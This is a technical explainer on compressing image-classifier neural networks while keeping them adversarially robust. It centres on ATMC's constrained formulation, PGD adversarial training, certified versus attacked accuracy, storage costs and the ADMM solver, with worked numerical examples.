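# Compressing and adversarially training a neural network as one constrained problem, and what a robustness certificate would add

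## What it means for a small network to be robust

Neural network compression makes a trained network smaller, so that it needs less memory, time or energy to run. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody has altered the input slightly to cause a wrong one. A network in a car or a phone may need both. Researchers have mostly studied the two in isolation, as Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues noted in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), and their results conflict on whether one network can have both. Gui, Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to combine them in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which proposed Adversarially Trained Model Compression (ATMC).

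Most of this work concerns image classifiers. The network takes an image's pixel values, passes them through a series of layers and returns one score per class, such as "cat" or "truck". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right class a low probability.

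### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the network misclassify it. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) count a change as adversarial only if the network classified the original input correctly.

How slight is slight? The threat model settles this: it is the set of changes an attacker is allowed. The usual choice in this literature lets the attacker move every pixel value independently, up or down, by at most ε. The allowed versions of an image x then form the set

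> B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

Its name is the ε-ball, although with this way of measuring distance (the L∞ norm) it has the shape of a box.

Pixel values run from 0 to 255. Some papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so their ε of 4/255 or 8/255 is the same as an ε of 4 or 8 on the original scale. At 8/255, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values. Even counting only whole-number changes, a single picture has about 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, which is far too many to test one by one.

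Ordinary networks misclassify images after far smaller changes than that. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet50 classifier at ε = 4/255, moving each pixel value by one level per step. For the median image, the attack needed three steps to succeed, by which point no pixel value had moved by more than three levels out of 255.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L(θ; x, y) small on average over images x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even at the worst point of each image's box. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

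> minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(θ; x′, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If the inner maximum were close to zero for an image, no attack using allowed changes could fool the network on it. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a realistic network, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the box.

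Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. The attack starts at the image itself or at a random point in its box. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves every value by a fixed step α in the harmful direction. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the box; this is the projection. Then the attack repeats the whole procedure from the new point:

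> x′ ← projection onto B(x, ε) of [ x′ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x′) ]

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an attack with seven steps of two pixel levels each and an ε of eight levels. Training alternates between attacking a batch of images and updating the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary data.

To test whether PGD reaches a peak close to the highest one, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks of nearly the same height, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD is hard to beat with other gradient methods, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that every run could have missed a narrow, higher peak.

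Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a named attack has altered them. The same network can have very different attacked accuracies depending on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its attacked accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy, since the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training.

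### Three ways to make a network smaller

Gui and colleagues named model size, delay and energy use as the obstacles to running image networks on small connected devices. One of their test networks, a ResNet34, has about 21 million 32-bit weights, which take up about 85 megabytes. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) gives energy use and the need to run in real time on the device as the reasons for pruning.

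Pruning sets weights to zero. Factorisation replaces a weight matrix with a product of matrices that together take less memory. Quantization restricts the weights, and sometimes the values passed between layers, to a few levels. The table shows each method applied to the same made-up 3 × 3 matrix.

| Version | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | What the device stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 | 1.8, −0.9, 0.2 | −0.8, 0.4, −0.1 | nine 32-bit numbers (288 bits) |
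| Pruned, single weights | 0.9, 0, 0 | 1.8, −0.9, 0 | −0.8, 0, 0 | four 32-bit numbers (128 bits) and their positions |
| Pruned, whole row | 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 | 1.8, −0.9, 0.2 | removed | six 32-bit numbers (192 bits) |
| Factorised | 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 | 1.8, −0.8, 0.2 | −0.9, 0.4, −0.1 | the column (1, 2, −1) and the row (0.9, −0.4, 0.1): six 32-bit numbers (192 bits) |
| Quantized to steps of 0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0 | 2, −1, 0 | −1, 0.5, 0 | nine 3-bit codes (27 bits) and the list of levels |

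Unstructured pruning removes single weights; here it keeps the four largest and drops the rest. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, each of which is a row of the matrix. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Pruning* that unstructured pruning usually preserves more accuracy at the same size, but its scattered zeros bring little speed-up on ordinary hardware, whereas removing rows leaves a smaller matrix. Factorising a 3 × 3 matrix into one column and one row reduces the number of entries by only a third. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the same factorisation would replace a million numbers with two thousand, but the product would rarely be close enough to the original, so practical methods keep many columns and rows.

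Papers use "pruning ratio" in opposite senses. In the tables of Gui and colleagues, a ratio of 0.005 means that 0.5% of the weights remain, while for Barsbey and colleagues a higher ratio means that more weights have been removed. The kept fraction, the share of weights left non-zero, avoids this ambiguity. It is 4/9 for the second line of the table.

### Why clean accuracy can mislead

The margin of an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the network is right when the margin is positive. Suppose compression reduces an image's margin from 3 to 1, and the worst allowed change to the image lowers the margin by 2 in both networks. Both networks classify the unaltered image correctly, so clean accuracy doesn't reflect the difference, but only the original network classifies the altered image correctly. Compression can also cause this failure without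 changing the margin on the unaltered image, by making the network more sensitive, so that the same change lowers the margin by more.

In their benchmark, Piras and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. One method they tested, PwoA, prunes an adversarially trained network and then fine-tunes it to imitate the original network's outputs.

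| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 81.30% | 49.48% |
| PwoA, structured, kept fraction 25% | 81.77% | 37.85% |
| PwoA, unstructured, kept fraction 5% | 82.58% | 41.25% |

Someone who checked only clean accuracy would conclude that pruning had slightly improved the network. Other methods in the benchmark lost less, so the size of the drop is due to this method rather than pruning in general.

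A network can lose robustness before any of its weights are removed. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network, on photographs of house numbers. They added a penalty that concentrates the weights in a few neurons, which prepares the network for pruning. Compared with no penalty, the strongest one lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 87.5% and accuracy under attack from 38.4% to 8.3%.

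Gui and colleagues called lost robustness the "hidden price" of compression. The networks they pruned without any adversarial training kept their clean accuracy and did badly under attack, but this comparison mixes the effect of pruning with the absence of any defence. The PwoA figures are better evidence because that network was robust before pruning. Results in the wider literature are more mixed. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed the experiments and found that pruning within certain limits may preserve or even improve robustness. Past a critical point, robustness drops before accuracy does.

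A likely reason for that order is that robustness takes more capacity. A robust network has to separate the boxes around unaltered images, not just the points that represent the images themselves, and this takes a more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues trained digit classifiers of increasing size, starting with one that had two filters (small pattern detectors) in its first layer and four in its second. When trained against PGD, small networks gave the same answer for every picture, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

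### Certified accuracy, and the order of the three figures

When one attack fails, another might still succeed. A verifier is a program that tries to rule this out by proving that no allowed change alters the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the answer is correct under every allowed change. The figure we want is true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network actually classifies correctly under every allowed change. It lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), so no known method does it in reasonable time for every network.

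The order of the figures follows from the direction in which each method errs. Let L* be the true worst loss in the box around one image. An attack returns some point of the box, and the loss there cannot exceed the maximum, so the attack's loss is at most L*. A verifier works with a sound bound, a computed limit that no allowed input can exceed, so its figure is at least L*:

> loss found by an attack ≤ L* ≤ sound upper bound on the loss

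The attack therefore underestimates the danger, and the bound overestimates it.

Accuracy counts right and wrong answers, so the last step goes through the margin. Let m* be the smallest margin anywhere in the box. A verifier computes a number that is guaranteed to be no larger than m*. If that number is positive, m* is positive, and the image is truly robust. If m* is positive, every point in the box has a positive margin, including whichever point an attack returns, and so the image survives every attack. Each certified image is thus truly robust, and each truly robust image survives. Counting images gives

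> certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

The last inequality holds because an image that the network misclassifies without an attack also counts as a failure under attack. The chain of inequalities requires every figure to be for the same network, test images and threat model, so it can't combine a figure for 4/255 with one for 8/255.

With invented counts for 100 test images it might look like this:

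| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any change | 15 |
| Right when unaltered, fooled by the attack | 30 |
| Survives the attack, but a successful change exists | 7 |
| Truly robust, but the verifier finds no proof | 8 |
| Proved robust | 40 |

On 100 test images, clean accuracy is 85%, attacked accuracy is 55%, true robust accuracy is 48% and certified accuracy is 40%. The attack therefore misses 7 images that are vulnerable, and the certificate misses 8 that are robust. In practice the tester can't tell these two groups apart, and knows only that 15 images are undecided and that true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. A stronger attack can expose some of the 7 and lower the upper limit, while a tighter bound can prove some of the 8 robust and raise the lower limit.

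The PwoA accuracies under attack, 49.48% before pruning and 37.85% after, are also upper limits on true robust accuracy. They do not prove that true robustness fell, because AutoAttack might have missed more vulnerable images on the original network than on the pruned one. For robustness not to have fallen, it would have to have missed more than eleven extra images in every hundred, which is unlikely, but attack results cannot rule it out.

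The width of the undecided band depends heavily on training. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The network trained with PGD had 78.71% clean and 35.93% attacked accuracy. Its certified accuracy was about zero, as the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. Another network was trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network. It had 35.48% attacked and 35.28% certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 48.51%, about 30 points lower than the PGD network's. The IBP network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between 35.28% and 35.48%, while the PGD network's could be almost anything up to 35.93%.

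## Stating compression and robustness as one constrained problem

Adversarial training by itself puts no limit on the size of the network. ATMC (Gui and colleagues, 2019) keeps the min-max objective and limits both the number of non-zero weights and the number of different values those weights take. Carreira-Perpiñán (2017), in *Model compression as constrained optimization, with application to neural nets. Part I*, had already written pruning, quantization and low-rank factorisation as constraints on ordinary training. Gui and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with the loss under attack and put all three kinds of compression into the same problem.

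### Splitting each weight matrix

Let W be the weight matrix of one layer, with m rows and n columns. Instead of W itself, ATMC stores three matrices that produce it:

> W = UV + C

U is an m × m matrix, and V and C have the same shape as W. Two counts describe how much storage each matrix needs. For U, ‖U‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries, and |U|₀ is the number of different non-zero values among them.

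In ATMC's form, the extra term C can correct errors left by factorisation. The factorised version of the 3 × 3 matrix used earlier to compare compression methods was off by 0.1 in two entries, and C can hold those two corrections.

| Matrix | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Non-zeros | Different non-zero values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| V | 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
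| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |

Eight non-zeros now reproduce all nine original weights exactly. Carreira-Perpiñán and Idelbayev (2021), in *Model compression as constrained optimization, with application to neural nets. Part V*, studied sums of this kind without adversarial training. They point out that pruning normally removes weights, but when combined with another compressed part it adds a few corrections to that part. The best type of compression to combine with the corrections depended on the network. ResNets lost no accuracy with one bit per weight plus a few full-precision corrections, whereas VGG networks, an older design, compressed better with a low-rank part plus corrections.

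Unstructured pruning and low-rank factorisation are special cases of W = UV + C. If U or V is zero, then W = C, and limiting the non-zeros in C is unstructured pruning. If C is zero and only r columns of U contain non-zeros, then only the r matching rows of V affect the product. W is then a sum of r column-times-row products, so its rank is at most r. This is low-rank factorisation, and it needs up to r(m + n) non-zeros.

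ATMC allows low rank but doesn't impose it. U is m × m by default, so UV can have any rank that an m × n matrix can have. ATMC limits only the number of non-zeros in U and V, which makes UV a product of two sparse matrices. In an ordinary low-rank factorisation, by contrast, the columns and rows are usually dense, so each column-row pair connects nearly every input of the layer to nearly every output. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses sparse factors for this reason, though to trace how a network computes its answers rather than to shrink it.

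Since ATMC allows plain pruning as a solution, its best network can't have a higher training loss than the best plainly pruned network under the same limits. But an algorithm may not find the best network, and a lower training loss doesn't guarantee a lower loss on test images.

### The objective and the two limits

For a network with L layers, numbered l = 1 to L, the full problem is

> minimise over all Uₗ, Vₗ and Cₗ: the sum over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(θ; x′, y) ]
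>
> subject to: the sum over all layers of ( ‖Uₗ‖₀ + ‖Vₗ‖₀ + ‖Cₗ‖₀ ) ≤ k
>
> and, in every layer: |Uₗ|₀ ≤ 2ᵇ, |Vₗ|₀ ≤ 2ᵇ, |Cₗ|₀ ≤ 2ᵇ

Here θ stands for all the matrices together. The objective is that of Mądry and colleagues, with a sum in place of the average.

The number k is the total number of non-zeros in the network. It is not divided among the layers in advance, so training can leave one layer nearly full and another nearly empty. The number b is the bit width. With b = 8, each matrix can use up to 256 different non-zero values, and the device can store each non-zero as an 8-bit index into a list of those values. Training sets the values too, and they need not be evenly spaced. Zero doesn't count towards the 256, because the device doesn't store zeros. In the 3 × 3 example, k has to be at least 8, and b = 2 is enough because no matrix uses more than four non-zero values.

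The problem limits the network's size and maximizes its robustness on the training images within that limit. A designer might instead want the smallest network whose loss under attack stays below some level, but that limit would be much harder to enforce. We can count non-zeros exactly, whereas an attack only estimates the worst loss in the box. Loss also depends on the data, while the number of non-zeros is the same for every image. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) warn in *Position* that a network can satisfy a limit on loss on its training data and break it on new data.

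### Steps in turn, penalties or constraints

One of two common alternatives to hard constraints is to compress in steps: train the network adversarially, remove the smallest weights, retrain, then quantize what is left. This gives exact control over size, since the user decides what share of the weights to remove and how many bits to use. The drawback, according to Carreira-Perpiñán and Idelbayev, is that the procedure is greedy. The pruning step chooses which weights to keep before the effect of quantizing them is known. The steps do interact. Qu, Aponte and colleagues (2025) note in *Automatic Joint Structured Pruning and Quantization for Efficient Neural Network Training* that heavily pruned networks are usually more sensitive to quantization and so need more bits.

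Pruning in a separate step also relies on retraining to recover lost accuracy. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, compared it with constrained training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed the half of the filters with the smallest weights from every layer of a trained ResNet50. Error on unaltered images rose from 23.9% to 99.75%, then fell to 29.16% after twenty passes through the training data. Training under a limit of 50% per layer gave 27.89% without retraining. At a milder limit of 90%, pruning and retraining did slightly better, with 24.68% against 24.97%. The experiment did not involve adversarial attacks, so it is evidence about compression only.

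The other alternative is to add a penalty to the loss:

> minimise: loss under attack + λ × number of non-zeros

The user chooses λ, the penalty per weight, but learns the network's size only when training ends. Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with this kind of penalty, again without adversarial training, and varied λ over several orders of magnitude. The network stayed more than 80% dense over most of that range, then dropped suddenly below 40%. Ramirez and colleagues counted the training runs needed to find a suitable λ for another network, which had to lose at least half its weights. They started with one run that kept 25% of the weights and one that kept 85%, and needed five more full runs to get close to the target.

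More runs don't always help, because some sizes may be unreachable with any penalty coefficient. Suppose that only three networks are possible: a large one with 10 million weights and a loss of 0.2, a medium one with 5 million and 0.5, and a small one with 1 million and 0.6. Let λ be the penalty per million weights. The medium network beats the large one only if λ is above 0.06, and it beats the small one only if λ is below 0.025. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the penalty never selects the medium network. A limit of 5 million weights selects it directly. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur in a continuous problem, where every coefficient leads to one of two extremes. This might explain the sudden drop in the ResNet18 experiment, although the training procedure could also have caused it.

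With two kinds of compression, the user has to balance several penalties at once. Qu and colleagues criticise earlier joint methods because users cannot predict the final compression until the run finishes. Their method fixes the number of structures to remove and a range of bit widths for every layer.

With hard constraints, the user specifies the size directly, but how closely the network meets it depends on the solver. Gallego-Posada and colleagues use a penalty coefficient that adjusts automatically during training, rising while the network is too large and falling once the limit is met. With targets of 70%, 50% and 30% for the whole ResNet50, the trained networks ended at 70.78%, 50.18% and 30.31%. Projection is stricter because it moves the weights back inside the limit whenever they leave it. Ramirez and colleagues recommend it when the nearest allowed point is easy to compute. In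 ATMC, that point is easy to compute for each limit separately but not for both together, so its algorithm works on two copies of the weights.

A penalty is still reasonable when a designer wants a smaller network but doesn't need a particular size. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, and acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or fail to converge. The case for a constraint is strong when the network has to fit into a fixed amount of memory.

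### Choosing k and b

ATMC leaves the user to choose k and b, and different pairs give the same nominal size. Counting only the codes for the weights, 850,000 bits can store about 26,600 weights at 32 bits each, 106,000 at 8 bits or 213,000 at 4 bits. The formulation doesn't determine which choice gives the most robust network. Gui and colleagues tried b = 32, effectively no quantization, and b = 8, each with a range of values for k. They acknowledged that a finer or joint search might find better combinations.

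Some of the same researchers removed the choice in Yang, Gui and colleagues (2019), *Automatic Neural Network Compression by Sparsity-Quantization Joint Learning*, which has a single limit on the total number of bits:

> the sum over layers of ( bits per weight in the layer × non-zeros in the layer ) ≤ budget

Training then divides the budget between more weights and more precise weights, separately for each layer. Removing a weight from an 8-bit layer frees four times as much budget as removing one from a 2-bit layer, and the method accounts for this. But it minimises ordinary loss, so the division it produces isn't evidence about which division is best for robustness.

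Solving a single constrained problem can take more than one training run. The example that Gui and colleagues published with their code has four stages. It trains a full-size network adversarially, reduces it to a kept fraction of 0.5%, switches to the UV + C form at 32 bits, and then adds the 8-bit limit. The joint problem therefore starts from the result of earlier steps, but the code continues to enforce the limit on non-zeros in the last two stages, so training can still change which weights are kept.

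### Counting operations or energy instead

A limit on stored weights is the right constraint if memory is scarce. If battery life or response time matters more, the constraint should instead limit arithmetic operations or energy, as Gui and colleagues suggest.

The replacement changes which weights are expensive. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and uses the same weights at every position. A weight in a layer with a 32 × 32 output takes part in up to 1,024 multiplications per image, while a weight in a layer with a 4 × 4 output takes part in at most 16. Both take up the same amount of memory. For ATMC, a limit on operations would have this form:

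> the sum over layers of [ output positions in layer l × ( ‖Uₗ‖₀ + ‖Vₗ‖₀ + ‖Cₗ‖₀ ) ] ≤ budget

A compressed network can keep different proportions of its filters, weights and operations. Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to the 50% target, which limited the share of switches left on, where each switch turns a whole filter on or off. The trained network had 50.18% of its switches on, 42.47% of its weights and 58.00% of its operations.

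Energy use also depends on moving data, since fetching a number from a chip's main memory takes more energy than fetching it from a small memory nearby. In *Energy-Constrained Compression for Deep Neural Networks via Weighted Sparse Projection*, Yang, Zhu and Liu (2018) modeled the energy used by computation and data movement on a common type of AI chip, and constrained that estimate. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, pruning the smallest weights left 8% of the network's weights and reduced its energy use to 34% of the original. Their method kept 31% of the weights but reduced energy use to 26%, with a slightly smaller loss of accuracy. A designer with a limited battery who chose the network with fewer weights would therefore have chosen the one that used more energy.

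The new limit makes the projection harder. Under a limit on the number of weights, the projection only has to keep the k largest. When weights use different amounts of energy, choosing which to keep becomes a knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most value into a limited capacity. This problem is NP-hard, so Yang, Zhu and Liu use an approximation that favours weights with a large squared value per unit of energy.

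Fewer operations don't guarantee a faster network. Barker, Paraskeva and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models*, timed pruned language models on a small Nvidia device. Most of the programs written for finely scattered zeros were slower than ordinary dense multiplication, even with most of the weights removed. A limit on response time therefore requires measurements from the actual device.

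### What the stored network takes up

Even when memory is the budget, the number of non-zero weights multiplied by b understates the size, because the device must also store each weight's position. Gui and colleagues compute size as the number of non-zeros times the bits per non-zero, plus storage for the quantization thresholds, but don't count the positions. The calculation below starts from their figure of 680,482,816 bits for an uncompressed ResNet34 (21,265,088 weights of 32 bits each), but is not theirs.

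Keeping 0.5% of the weights leaves about 106,325. At 8 bits each, they take 0.85 million bits, an 800-fold reduction. If the kept weights are scattered without any pattern, a code for their positions has to represent any of the roughly 2^966,000 ways to choose 106,325 positions out of 21,265,088. That takes about 0.97 million bits, or 9.1 bits per kept weight. The positions therefore take more space than the weights and bring the total to 1.82 million bits, a reduction of about 375-fold.

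Simpler ways of recording positions cost more:

| How the device records positions | Bits for positions | Total with 8-bit weights | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 0 | 0.85 million | 800-fold |
| Most compact code for scattered positions | 0.97 million | 1.82 million | 375-fold |
| A 25-bit position number for each kept weight | 2.66 million | 3.51 million | 194-fold |
| One bit for every original weight, kept or not | 21.27 million | 22.12 million | 31-fold |

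The one-bit map in the last line can be a reasonable choice for less sparse networks. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) uses it for language models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, where far more of the weights are non-zero. At a kept fraction of 0.5%, almost the entire map is zeros.

Two other things add to ATMC's storage. First, U, V and C together have at least three times as many positions as W, which raises the minimum from 9.1 to about 10.7 bits per kept weight. Second, each matrix needs its own list of values. A full list of 256 values at 32 bits takes 8,192 bits, and the 34 main layers of a ResNet34 have 102 such matrices, so the lists could take another 0.84 million bits. Gui and colleagues' formula includes this kind of storage, but the 800-fold figure leaves it out. With both additions, the reduction would be about 240-fold.

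Compressed sizes often leave out the positions of the kept weights. Yang, Gui and colleagues say they leave them out because different ways of indexing could make comparisons unfair. They report an 836-fold reduction for a ResNet50 that keeps 2.2% of its weights at an average of 1.8 bits. Adding the most compact code for scattered positions, about 6.9 bits per kept weight, would lower this to about 170-fold. The omission affects the ratio most when the weights have few bits.

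Counting the storage for positions also affects the choice of b. Without positions, going from 32 to 8 bits makes the network four times smaller. With 9.1 bits for each position, the storage per kept weight falls from 41.1 to 17.1 bits, so the network becomes only 2.4 times smaller. Going from 8 to 4 bits then reduces its size by another 23%, rather than by half.

Restricting where the kept weights may lie reduces the memory needed to store their positions. Barker and colleagues calculated the memory for a matrix of 16-bit weights with half of them removed. A standard format for scattered weights, which stores a 32-bit column number with each kept weight, took 1.5 times as much memory as the original matrix. The matrix took 0.56 times as much if exactly two weights remained in every group of four, and 0.5 times as much if whole rows or columns were removed.

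## Solving the problem by alternating updates

When a network's weights must satisfy one hard limit, it can be trained by projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies the limit. ATMC has two limits, and Gui and colleagues judged projecting onto both at once too complicated, so their algorithm uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) with two copies of the weights. One copy always meets the limit on the number of non-zero weights, the other always meets the limit on the number of distinct values, and training draws the copies together.

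### Why each projection is easy alone

For the limit on non-zeros, the projection keeps the k largest weights by absolute value. Setting a weight w to zero adds w² to the squared distance, so removing the smallest weights increases it least. For the limit on values, the projection divides weights into groups and replaces each weight with its group's average. This is one-dimensional clustering, for which fast approximate methods exist.

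Which weights to keep and which values they should share depend on each other. Take the weights 1, −0.9 and 0.8, with at most two non-zeros and only one allowed non-zero value. Keeping the two largest in magnitude leaves 1 and −0.9, which have opposite signs and cannot share a value. The best quantization then rounds −0.9 to zero, giving [1, 0, 0] at a squared distance of 1.45 from the original. The nearest point that meets both limits is [0.9, 0, 0.9], at 0.83, which keeps the 0.8 that pruning removed. Quantizing first finds that point here, but it can go wrong in other cases because each shared value is an average that may include weights that pruning then removes.

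ATMC's separate projections are easy partly because every layer has the same bit width. Yang and colleagues use a single bit budget, which turns both projections into knapsack problems that their algorithm solves approximately with greedy methods. Choosing weights under an energy limit is also a knapsack problem.

### The objective with two copies

Let θ be the copy with at most k non-zeros and θ′ the copy with at most 2ᵇ different non-zero values per matrix. A third set of numbers, u, has one entry for each weight. ATMC's objective is then

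> minimise over θ and θ′, and maximise over u: loss under attack at θ + ρ ⟨u, θ − θ′⟩ + (ρ/2) ‖θ − θ′‖²

This is an augmented Lagrangian. The product ⟨u, θ − θ′⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ρ is a positive number that the user chooses. If the copies differ anywhere, some u makes the objective as large as we like, so only equal copies can solve the problem. The two extra terms combine into one square:

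> ρ ⟨u, θ − θ′⟩ + (ρ/2) ‖θ − θ′‖² = (ρ/2) ‖θ − θ′ + u‖² − (ρ/2) ‖u‖²

The last term contains neither copy. When the algorithm updates θ or θ′, it therefore only has to consider the first square.

The variable u is needed because the squared penalty alone can leave a permanent gap between θ and θ′. Suppose the loss has a constant slope of 0.01 in one weight, and ρ is 0.05. With the penalty alone, θ settles 0.2 away from θ′, where the penalty balances the slope. With u, the disagreement adds up from round to round until u offsets the slope by itself. The two copies can then agree, provided θ′ has not moved.

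### One round of the loop

Each round starts by attacking a batch of images with PGD against θ. Gui and colleagues used seven steps with an ε of four pixel levels for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and the house-number photographs of SVHN. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they used 16 steps with an ε of 76 levels. Their step-size formula gives about 0.7 levels for the first three datasets and 5 for MNIST, so the steps add up to slightly more than ε.

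Next, the algorithm takes one gradient step on θ and projects:

> θ ← the k largest entries of [ θ − γ · gradient of ( loss on the altered images + (ρ/2) ‖θ − θ′ + u‖² ) ], zeros elsewhere

Here γ is the learning rate. The selection compares the entries of U, V and C across all layers. An entry at zero becomes nonzero only if this one step makes it larger than the smallest entry kept. This is unlikely at a low learning rate, so the weights kept at the start of this stage are more likely to be kept again. The selection also depends on how U and V are scaled. Multiplying U by ten and dividing V by ten leaves UV unchanged but makes the entries of U more likely to be kept.

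The third step replaces θ′ with a quantized version of θ + u. Gui and colleagues use a variant of k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, that works on each matrix separately:

1. Pick 2ᵇ non-zero entries at random as the starting levels, and add a level at zero.
2. Assign every entry to its nearest level.
3. Move each level to the average of its entries, except the level at zero, which stays there.
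4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes, then round every entry to its level.

With b = 8, this makes 257 clusters. Fixing one level at zero makes pruning and quantization compatible. In ordinary k-means, the cluster around zero would also contain some small non-zero weights, so its average might be 0.01, and every pruned weight in that matrix would become 0.01.

The last step updates the running disagreement:

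> u ← u + θ − θ′

### Six weights worked through

Suppose a matrix has six weights, with k = 3 and b = 1, which allows two distinct non-zero values. A gradient step has produced [0.9, 0.1, 0.5, −0.2, −0.8, 0.05], and u is still zero. Keeping the three weights largest in magnitude gives the first θ in the table. Clustering then puts 0.9 and 0.5 in one group, whose average is 0.7, and −0.8 in another.

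| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.9, 0, 0.5, 0, −0.8, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.9, 0, −0.8, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0.7, 0, −0.8, 0 |
| θ + old u | 0.9, 0, 0.5, 0, −0.8, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0.7, 0, −0.8, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0.7, 0, −0.8, 0 |
| θ′ | 0.7, 0, 0.7, 0, −0.8, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0.7, 0, −0.8, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0.7, 0, −0.8, 0 |
| new u | 0.2, 0, −0.2, 0, 0, 0 | all zero | all zero |

The table assumes that, from the second round on, the loss is flat and each update of θ reaches the minimum of the penalty, at θ′ − u. In round 2, θ overshoots as the first weight falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the third rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This cancels the disagreement stored in u, and in round 3 θ settles on θ′. With a flat loss, the penalty without u would have moved θ to θ′ in one update, but u is necessary once the loss has a slope.

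K-means starts from randomly chosen levels, and a bad start can give a poor result. If it picks 0.9 and 0.5, −0.8 is closer to zero than to either of them, so the algorithm rounds it to zero and stops, with a squared error of 0.64 instead of 0.08. One in three possible pairs of starting levels leads to this result. Restarting several times, or starting from the previous round's levels, would reduce the risk.

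The other is a θ that moves too slowly. If each gradient step covers only a tenth of the way to θ′ − u, then in round 2 θ is [0.86, 0, 0.54, 0, −0.8, 0] and θ + u is [1.06, 0, 0.34, 0, −0.8, 0]. The nearest vector with two non-zero values is now [1.06, 0, 0, 0, −0.8, 0], so the third weight of θ′ becomes zero. One round later it is non-zero again, and θ′ has 0.836 in both the first and third positions. The weight switches because u has grown faster than θ could adjust.

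ATMC's published loop can have this problem because it updates u after every gradient step. Yang and colleagues update u once per pass through the training data, which is about 390 steps on CIFAR-10, and saw no improvement from more frequent updates. At their initial learning rate of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.05, that many steps would move θ about 86% of the way to its target if the loss were flat, even without the momentum they use. ATMC's released code may also update θ′ less often than the published loop does, since Gui and colleagues' example sets a quantization interval of 10 for the 8-bit stage.

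### What theory promises

ADMM was designed for convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one. ATMC's loss is not convex, and neither of its limits defines a convex set. For example, the midpoint between two networks with k non-zeros each can have up to 2k. *A general system for heuristic minimization of convex functions over non-convex sets* (Diamond, Takapoui and Boyd, 2017) presents ADMM as a heuristic even when only the set is non-convex. cvx-learning's *Nonconvex Problem* notes that for such sets the method may not converge, and if it does, the result may not be optimal.

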